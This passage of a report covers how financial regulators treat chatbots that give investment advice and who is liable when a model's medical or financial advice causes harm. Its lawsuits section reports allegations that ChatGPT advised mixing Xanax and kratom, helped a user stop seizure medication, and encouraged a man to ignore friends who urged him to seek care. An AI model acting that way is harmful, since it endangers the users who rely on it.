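|---|---|---|
| Information | What a share fund is, what it charges, and that its value can fall | Not regulated advice |
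| General guidance | People who need money within five years usually keep it in cash, and people with credit card debt usually pay that off first | Not regulated advice |
| Personal recommendation | At 34, with £20,000 saved, he should put £15,000 into a particular named fund | Regulated advice, if someone gives it by way of business |

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA's board commissioned, makes the same distinction. Regulated advice makes a recommendation based on someone's circumstances, while guidance provides information or narrows the options.

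The general guidance is the best of these answers for this man because it might remind him that he needs the money for a flat next year. Regulation requires whoever gives the personal recommendation to ask about his plans and debts first, but it does not in itself make the recommendation any better.

Conversations rarely fit one row of the table. A model might start by explaining funds, then learn the man's age and savings, and name a fund in its sixth reply. Small differences in wording also matter. British law defines investment advice as advice about a particular investment, so telling him to buy "a global share fund" without naming one may not count. In the United States, the same advice might count, because staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have long treated advice to hold securities instead of other assets as investment advice.

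### Who counts as an adviser in the United States

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. The Act excludes several groups, including publishers of genuine newspapers and financial magazines. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to investment newsletters because their advice was impersonal, with every subscriber receiving the same text regardless of what they owned.

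A chatbot that tailors its answer to a user's savings resembles an adviser more than a newsletter, and its developer may receive compensation through subscriptions or advertising. But the developer could argue that its business is selling a general assistant, not investment advice. No court appears to have settled whether such a developer should be regulated as an adviser.

A company that advertises a specialised model as an investment adviser would find that defence much harder to make. As an adviser, it owes its clients two fiduciary duties, which the SEC set out in a 2019 interpretation:

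- **Care:** the adviser must give advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. A tool that recommended a share fund without asking when the man needed his money would probably breach this duty.
- **Loyalty:** the adviser must not put its own interests first, and must disclose conflicts fully enough for the client to give informed consent. If a fund company pays the tool's owner for each sale, the client has to know.

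Brokers, who buy and sell securities for customers, follow a separate rule called Regulation Best Interest. Since June 2020, it has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a security or an investment strategy. Unlike an adviser, a broker usually has no duty to monitor the investment afterwards. These duties apply whether a person or a model produced the recommendation.

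#### What brokers must do with a model's output

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is an industry body that regulates brokers under the SEC's oversight. According to its 2026 oversight report, FINRA's rules are technologically neutral and still apply when a firm uses generative AI.

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system designed for its business. A firm that uses a model to help with supervision may need to consider how accurate and reliable the model is.

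Under the communications rules, a qualified supervisor must usually approve a written message in advance if the firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Messages that reach fewer people count as correspondence, which the firm can review afterwards. A chatbot that writes a different answer for each of 10,000 customers could therefore produce 10,000 pieces of correspondence that nobody approved in advance. FINRA made clear in May 2024 guidance that the firm is still responsible for their content.

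The firm would probably check a sample. Suppose one answer in 200 contains a serious error, and a reviewer who recognises every such error reads 100 answers chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains no errors is:

(1 − 1/200)¹⁰⁰ = 0.61

The reviewer would therefore find nothing wrong 61% of the time. The firm would need to review about 600 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. It might find errors sooner by choosing answers that name a product or mention retirement than by sampling at random.

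Brokers must also keep their business communications, generally for at least three years. FINRA suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version they used and when, though it does not present this as a new obligation. Without those records, a firm might be unable to find out why a customer got a certain answer, because the model may answer differently after an update.

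FINRA found that firms mostly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information, so the output often goes to an employee rather than directly to the customer. A mistake can still affect the customer if, for instance, a summary of their file leaves out a debt and the employee bases a recommendation on that summary. FINRA also warns that general-purpose AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, may lack the knowledge needed for complex financial work.

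#### The withdrawn rule and false claims about AI

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule on technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. Under existing rules, firms can often deal with a conflict of interest by disclosing it. The proposal would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate the conflict, or neutralise its effect, if the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. Critics objected that the proposal defined the technology broadly enough to include ordinary spreadsheets.

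The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, together with 13 others, and said it would issue a new one if it decided to act. A broker whose model steers customers towards its most profitable funds still has to comply with Regulation Best Interest, but not with the stricter test the SEC had proposed.

The SEC has also acted against false claims about AI. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. The SEC found that Delphia had claimed to use clients' data in machine learning that it had not built, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. They paid $225,000 and $175,000 respectively, without admitting or denying the findings. In April 2025 the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of telling investors that AI completed purchases when contractors were making them by hand.

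These cases concerned what companies said about their technology, not whether a model gave customers bad advice. A firm could describe its model truthfully and still recommend unsuitable investments. The SEC would then have to rely on the fiduciary duties or Regulation Best Interest.

### The European Union's suitability rules

The EU's main law on investment services, MiFID II, also defines investment advice as a personal recommendation. Before making one, a firm must find out about the client's knowledge and experience, finances, ability to bear losses, investment aims and risk tolerance. A firm that cannot get the information it needs must not make a recommendation.

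The rules explicitly hold a firm fully responsible for assessing suitability when it gives advice through an automated system. A European bank's chatbot that received one of the 43-word messages from the American survey described earlier would therefore have to ask more questions or decline to recommend a product.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, issued a statement in May 2024 on firms' use of AI, including language models. Firms must act in clients' best interests whatever tools they use, and their management remains responsible for decisions made with AI. The statement also covers employees who use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT for work without their managers' approval. In March 2025 ESMA warned the public not to rely only on AI tools for investment decisions.

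The AI Act adds less regulation to financial advice than to medical devices. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not investment advice. Once the high-risk rules apply, they will cover a model that decides whether someone gets a loan, but a model that recommends how to invest £20,000 will mainly fall under MiFID II.

### How specialisation brings a product inside the British rules

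In the United Kingdom, companies need authorisation to carry out certain financial activities by way of business, and carrying them out without it is a crime. The boundary between these regulated activities and others is called the regulatory perimeter. The Treasury sets the perimeter, and the FCA can recommend changes.

The FCA treats general chatbots, unlike tools deployed for financial purposes, as outside its regulatory perimeter because companies have not set them up to help consumers with financial advice, research or decisions.

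Suppose a start-up gives a general model access to a store of fund documents, instructs it to ask about users' goals and recommend funds, and advertises it as an investment coach. The start-up would probably need authorisation. It would then have to follow the FCA's suitability rules and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under the Senior Managers Regime, named executives would have to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. The developer of the underlying model would have none of these obligations if it offered only its general chatbot, even if both products gave a customer identical answers.

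Specialisation increases a firm's legal exposure, but what the product is for matters more than how it was built. A start-up that made a financial coaching chatbot only by writing instructions for a model could need authorisation, while a developer that fine-tuned a model on financial text and released it for banks to build on might not be advising anyone.

This gives companies a perverse incentive. The man's deposit would be safer if the model asked when he needed the money. But a product that asks for such facts and uses them to recommend a fund is closer to regulated advice than one that answers without asking. A cautious company might therefore remove the questions and keep its answers vague, or avoid mentioning finance in its marketing while people still use its chatbot to make investment decisions.

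Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the FCA's view of general chatbots deserves serious scrutiny, though he acknowledges legal complications. One argument for his position is that the definition of advice has been wider for unauthorised companies than for most authorised firms since 2018. An unauthorised company can be giving regulated advice if it comments on the merits of buying a particular investment, even if it doesn't tailor the comment to the customer. A chatbot that tells a user to buy a named fund seems to do that. The FCA's answer depends on what the company set the product up to do. That answer is easier to defend for a chatbot that discusses recipes and homework than for one with a button labelled "investments".

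#### The ombudsman and the compensation scheme

Authorisation also gives customers ways to seek compensation. If a customer complains, the Financial Ombudsman Service can order an authorised firm to compensate them for unfair treatment. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme can pay customers if an authorised firm has failed and cannot meet their claims. Customers cannot get compensation through either just because an investment has lost value.

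If the man had used an authorised firm's tool, he could complain to the ombudsman that it never asked when he would need his money. A user of a general chatbot has neither protection. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that only 40% of 5,026 consumers surveyed in April knew that such a user would have no formal route to compensation.

A customer can also lose this protection if a company operates without the authorisation it needs, since both schemes generally cover only authorised firms. Someone who pays for a specialised investment chatbot should therefore look the company up on the FCA's register instead of assuming it is regulated.

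#### Targeted support

Only about 9% of British consumers receive traditional regulated advice. To reach more people, the FCA and the Treasury created targeted support, which lets an authorised firm make a recommendation designed for a group of people who share characteristics. For example, a pension company could suggest a higher contribution to customers in their forties who are saving too little.

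A regulated firm offering targeted support can only suggest what suits the customer's group, whereas a general chatbot can use everything a person has told it. Firms complained to Mills that they could not offer the personalised help that unregulated chatbots already give. Mills suggests reconsidering the limits later, if models improve and make fewer mistakes.

### The Mills Review and the FCA's response

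In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that exposed consumers to potentially serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who is accountable for any harm. The FCA launched the Mills Review the same month and published the result in July. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) connected the review with the MPs' criticism.

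Mills concludes that the existing framework is sound but that some parts will come under strain as people hand over more decisions. He describes five stages:

1. A person uses AI as a tool, for example to explain an account's terms.
2. The person and the AI work together, for example to compare savings accounts.
3. The AI recommends and the person decides.
4. The AI prepares an action and the person approves it.
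5. The AI acts within limits the person has set, and the person monitors the results.

The regulatory perimeter becomes harder to apply early on. At the second stage, a chatbot can already influence a choice by listing some products first. At the third, its recommendations start to resemble regulated advice. The Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty remain workable for longer because they apply to authorised firms whose managers the FCA can question.

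Mills made seven recommendations. The first is that the FCA should review general chatbots outside the perimeter within three to six months, by early January 2027 at the latest. The review would examine how people use them for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and how the legal tests apply to a conversation. The FCA could then change its guidance, recommend that the government move the perimeter, or leave the rules as they are. Mills also recommended developing a public-interest AI service to help people manage their money.

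In October the FCA said it was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work. EconoTimes does not identify the seventh, so its report does not show whether the perimeter review has begun. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, the same month ruled out advocating new legislation on AI. Her position is hard to reconcile with Mills's longer-term proposal that the FCA seek new powers, but it does not rule out new guidance.

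The FCA is currently asking developers of general chatbots to act, but not requiring them to. Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, called for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". The FCA set no deadline. The disclaimer studies described earlier give little reason to expect disclaimers to stop people from following bad advice.

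The FCA also published examples of good and poor practice for authorised firms. These examples add no new requirements. Rusu criticised firms for building tools that serve no defined need, exclude vulnerable customers or overstate what they can do.

#### Agents that move money

The FCA took a firmer line on agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, which sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some products may need authorisation when they launch, while others may evolve into regulated ones. The FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions.

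*UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company cannot avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), a regulated firm cannot pass its obligations on to the supplier of an AI agent; they stay with the firm and its senior managers.

The developer of a general chatbot that only discusses funds may be outside the regulatory perimeter today. If an update lets the chatbot buy a fund on the user's behalf, the developer may be arranging an investment, which is a separate regulated activity. The developer would then need to check again whether it is regulated, even if the chatbot's advice had not changed.

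### Should the rules extend to general chatbots?

One argument for extending the regulatory perimeter is that customers face the same risk whether they act on a recommendation from an investment coach or a general chatbot, but only the coach's owner has to check that the recommendation is suitable. Customers who mistakenly believe they have the same protection with the chatbot won't know to avoid it.

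Another argument is competition, because an authorised firm pays for supervision, records and complaints, while the developer of a general chatbot can influence the same decision without those costs. International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* reports that Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and financial advisers, wants the regulatory perimeter to maintain a level playing field. PIMFA's members compete with chatbots and would gain from stricter rules on them, but the argument could still be right.

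Mills is also concerned that chatbot owners might in future take payment for sending users to a particular lender or ranking one fund above another. Users would struggle to detect this from a fluent answer, and the practice could become widespread before regulators respond.

The main argument against extending regulation is that people would lose cheap help. To avoid the cost of authorisation, a developer might make its chatbot decline all personal questions about money. The wealthy could still pay an adviser, but many others would turn to forums and social media. According to Mills, Britons hold about £300 billion in accounts that pay little interest. Moving that money to accounts paying one percentage point more, which even a basic chatbot could suggest, would earn them an extra £3 billion a year.

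Some evidence suggests that the advice is worth keeping. In the American simulation described earlier, following a general model's advice would have brought most people closer to what economic theory recommends. But access to a chatbot does not guarantee good advice. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk told International Adviser that "a plausible-sounding chatbot" for everyone would not close the advice gap without a genuine understanding of the client. Rob Hillock, head of personal financial planning at Broadstone, says in City AM's *Use AI for investing at your own risk, warns watchdog* that AI cannot necessarily replicate the personal assessment needed to judge suitability, though he has an interest in saying so because financial planning is his business.

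Extended rules would also be hard to enforce. The FCA could require OpenAI or Google to seek authorisation, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company is giving the advice. A rule that covered only the largest developers might still reach most users.

Consumer law offers some protection without changing the regulatory perimeter. However, Mills notes that the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, found in 2025 that how well consumer law protects against harm from AI can depend on the context. Mills also found no sign that technology companies were trying to make financial services a core business, which weakens the case for acting immediately.

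Under the Designated Activities Regime, the Treasury can bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring every company that does it to become an authorised firm. These rules could, for example, make chatbot developers disclose payments from financial companies, or ban them from taking such payments for recommendations. That would deal with hidden conflicts of interest while leaving a chatbot free to explain pensions or suggest a better savings account. It would not help the man with the deposit, whose chatbot had no conflict of interest but failed to ask about the flat.

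## Who is liable when the advice causes loss

When a doctor or financial adviser passes on a model's bad advice, the patient or client can usually sue that professional or their employer under long-established rules. Claims against the companies behind the model are less certain, and no court appears to have decided whether a language model's medical advice was negligent or defective. A new EU law will make some injury claims easier to prove, but it does not cover investment losses.

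### Two losses and four possible defendants

Suppose the woman with type 1 diabetes rings her clinic, and a doctor enters her symptoms into a specialised tool. The tool does not mention ketoacidosis, and the doctor tells her she can wait until Monday. She survives with lasting kidney damage. Suppose also that an adviser uses a similar tool for the man with £20,000 and passes on its recommendation of a share fund without asking about the flat. Prices fall by a fifth and he loses £4,000. In both cases, one company built the tool on another company's general model.

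| Defendant | Claim for her injury | Claim for his loss |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor or adviser | Professional negligence | Professional negligence, though he would usually sue the firm |
| Clinic or advisory firm | Its employee's negligence, or its own | Breach of its duty to give suitable advice |
| Company that built the tool | Defective product, or negligence | Misleading statement |
| Supplier of the general model | Defective component, or negligence | Negligence, but a duty is hard to establish |

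#### The professional and the employer

To prove negligence, the woman must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent doctor and so caused her injury. The doctor clearly owed her a duty because she is a patient. An English court would assess the standard of care by asking whether a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. Few doctors would let a vomiting patient with type 1 diabetes wait without checking her ketones, and the tool's failure to prompt the check is a poor excuse for not thinking of it. A tool's logs can also be evidence against a doctor who ignored it, since they may contain a correct red alert.

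The clinic is liable for its employee's negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself. It could also be negligent in its own right, for example if it bought the tool without testing it.

The man has a simpler option in Britain, where a private customer can claim damages for a loss caused by a breach of the FCA's suitability rules without proving negligence. He must show that the firm broke the rules and that he would otherwise have kept his deposit in cash. If his savings account paid 4%, he would have had £20,800 after a year instead of £16,000, a loss of £4,800. If share prices had risen, he would have no loss to claim for, even though the advice would have been just as unsuitable.

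American clients have a narrower claim under federal law. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that they cannot claim damages when an adviser breaches its duties under the Investment Advisers Act, although they can cancel the contract and recover fees. They usually rely on state law or arbitration instead.

#### The companies behind the tool

English negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss unless the defendant took responsibility for the accuracy of what it told the claimant. A company that sells an "investment coach" to the public may have taken on that responsibility, but the supplier of the general model almost certainly has not, because it never dealt with the claimant.

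A small Canadian case shows how a claim over a misleading statement can succeed. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned the airline's own fares, not investment advice.

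The woman would need the companies' records to work out whose part of the system failed and led to her injury. If the tool's search fetched the wrong guideline, the general model may have summarised it accurately. If the guideline was right and the model left out the warning, the model's supplier is a more plausible defendant.

### Why causation is hard to prove

A model can give a safe answer to a question one day and a dangerous answer to the same question the next. Suppose the company reruns the woman's case 100 times and gets a correct answer 95 times. This helps a court decide whether the tool is defective, though five failures in 100 could be too many for an emergency. But she needs a record of the original exchange to show what the tool told her doctor. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning never saw the record of his exchange.

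Even with a record, she has to prove what would have happened otherwise. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 70% chance that a sound tool would have mentioned ketoacidosis, an 80% chance that the doctor would then have sent her to hospital, and an 80% chance that treatment that day would have saved her kidneys:

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.45

The whole chain is therefore slightly more likely to be false than true. English courts usually decide each disputed point separately and accept it if it is more likely true than not, so she could still win, though she would lose if the defendant defeated any one link.

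If she had asked a chatbot at home, the middle link would depend on her choice. The developer could argue that she would have stayed in bed whatever it told her, or that she was partly to blame for relying on it. A court that found her one-quarter responsible would typically reduce £100,000 in damages to £75,000. The Swiss patient whose stroke warning went untreated for a day would face both arguments, because his specialist had told him to seek care if the symptoms returned.

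### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, makes manufacturers liable for certain harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It lists software as a product, and its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, confirm that this includes AI systems and software people use over the internet.

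Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured patient must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but several rules help:

- If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume a defect.
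- Once she has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the injury if the two typically go together.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. The supplier of the general model may also be liable if its model made the product defective, unless it proves that the defect came from the product's design or from instructions it received from the product's maker. If both companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either.

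Developers may argue that a chatbot's answer is information, which the recitals exclude. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old law that a wrong health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The tip gave the time for leaving grated horseradish on the skin as hours instead of minutes. A patient could reply that a chatbot's answer, unlike a printed column, comes from software that is itself a product, and courts have not yet settled the question.

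The directive does not cover the man's £4,000 loss, because it applies to injury, damage to property and loss of personal data but not to pure economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, and reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses an agent causes. An investor can still sue under national contract or negligence law.

#### Which countries are ready

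Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany published its law on 27 October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but that parliament's website still showed no government bill on 4 December. Private parties generally cannot enforce a directive against each other before their country adopts it, so a delay could temporarily leave Austrian patients with the old rules.

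The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December. A chatbot on sale by then may stay under the old law, and lawyers could dispute whether a major update makes it a new product.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on a company's fault, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

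### What disclaimers can and cannot exclude

A company can use a disclaimer to try to exclude its liability, or to argue that nobody should have relied on the answer.

The law limits the first use, especially for injuries. British businesses cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by their negligence, and the EU directive bars companies from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person. In California, where patients and families have filed several suits against OpenAI, the state Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that a hospital could not make patients give up negligence claims. It is unclear whether that reasoning applies to chatbots.

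Companies have more freedom to limit liability for financial loss than for personal injury, though terms for British consumers must be fair and an authorised firm cannot exclude its duties under FCA rules. Terms of use also generally bind only the people who accepted them, so if a daughter asks ChatGPT about her father's chest pain, the terms would generally not bind him.

The argument about reliance can succeed. In 2025 a Georgia court dismissed a defamation claim over a false ChatGPT statement about a radio host, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors. But the journalist who received the statement had not believed it. A patient who followed a chatbot's advice is in a different position, particularly if the company invited health questions. Under the EU directive, a court would consider how a company presents its product, including any warnings, but also how people can be expected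 to use it. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that medical questions were unforeseeable, because by its own count more than 300 million people ask them each week.

### Current lawsuits

The lawsuits below concern health advice from ChatGPT, a general chatbot. Their claims are allegations, and the last reported step in each case is the filing of the complaint.

- Samuel Nelson's family sued in San Francisco on 12 May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax and kratom on the day of his overdose, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).
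- Scott Winters, the Florida pastor mentioned earlier, sued in the same court in July. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes his claim that GPT-4o diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control automatic functions such as heart rate, and that his long reliance on it led to a near-fatal blood clot in the lungs.
- The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued in California in late October. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. She died in February, as reported by Hill (2026), in *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication*.
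- Another man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment, as described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

The Winters case is reportedly the first lawsuit over harmful medical advice from a general chatbot, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. The Nelson family had sued ten weeks earlier, but their case concerned drug use rather than treatment for an illness.

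The Winters case could test disclaimers as a defence. According to eMarketer's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, Winters alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a physician but later stopped doing so, suggested specific drugs and encouraged him to ignore friends who urged him to get care. If he proves this, a general disclaimer will be a weaker defence because ChatGPT's advice contradicted it. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

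Winters and the epilepsy patient's parents also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. In California, breaking a safety law can help prove negligence, but the plaintiffs would still have to show that the advice caused the harm.

Older cases about mental health may settle some of the same questions sooner. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused a 23-year-old man's mental illness and suicide. A California court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) paused that suit and others early that year, during proceedings to bring them before one judge.

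One question is whether a chatbot is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable to readers who ate poisonous mushrooms, because the ideas in a book are not a product. But in 2025, according to the National Law Review, a Florida federal court allowed strict product liability and negligence claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a teenager's suicide. The court distinguished defects in the app's design from the ideas it expressed. It did not decide whether the family had proved its claims.

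### Should doctors or developers answer for errors?

Vaidya reports that the provider groups that commented to the FDA in October want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. Their position is reasonable, because a clinic usually cannot inspect a model's training data or test the model on thousands of cases.

Developers can argue that the doctor controls how the tool is used. She decides what to ask, has information about the patient that the tool lacks, and makes the final decision. This is a good defence when she leaves out an important symptom or uses the tool for something its maker warned against. It is weaker when the tool fails to recommend a critical test, since omissions are hard for her to notice.

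Developers should therefore be responsible for failures that testing could have revealed, and doctors for errors they could have prevented by supplying or checking facts. Under the EU directive, the patient avoids much of this argument, since a company whose product is defective cannot reduce what it owes her on the grounds that her doctor also made a mistake. The company may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor or clinic afterwards.

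### What insurers exclude

Doctors' own cover generally still applies if they remain in charge. Medical Protection's *New policy* (2025) offers members help with claims involving AI if a human makes the final decision. It excludes fully autonomous systems and treatment outside the doctor's usual field, so a psychiatrist who relied on a model to treat a heart condition could be left without help. The chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, an American malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that the company had no AI exclusion in October 2025.

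Businesses face more exclusions. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that many of their policies used to cover AI simply because they did not mention it, which lawyers call "silent AI". Insurers worry that one fault could produce thousands of identical claims at once. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, and would probably apply to the woman's claim against the company that built the tool.

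The man's loss would normally fall under a different policy, errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The exclusion applies to any use of AI, so a firm whose policy includes it might have no cover even if its adviser had used a model only to draft the recommendation.

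It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the ISO wording did not know how many insurers had adopted it. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading and most clients had not checked their cover. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

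A company is still liable for claims its insurance excludes, but a start-up may be unable to pay them. The woman might then have to recover her money from the doctor, the clinic or the model's supplier. Medical Protection also excludes claims from defects in the AI, so the doctor's cover could depend on whether the woman's lawyers blame the doctor's judgement or the tool. Before buying a tool, a clinic could ask the supplier for its insurance policy, including any exclusions, and for a written promise to pay claims caused by the tool's errors.
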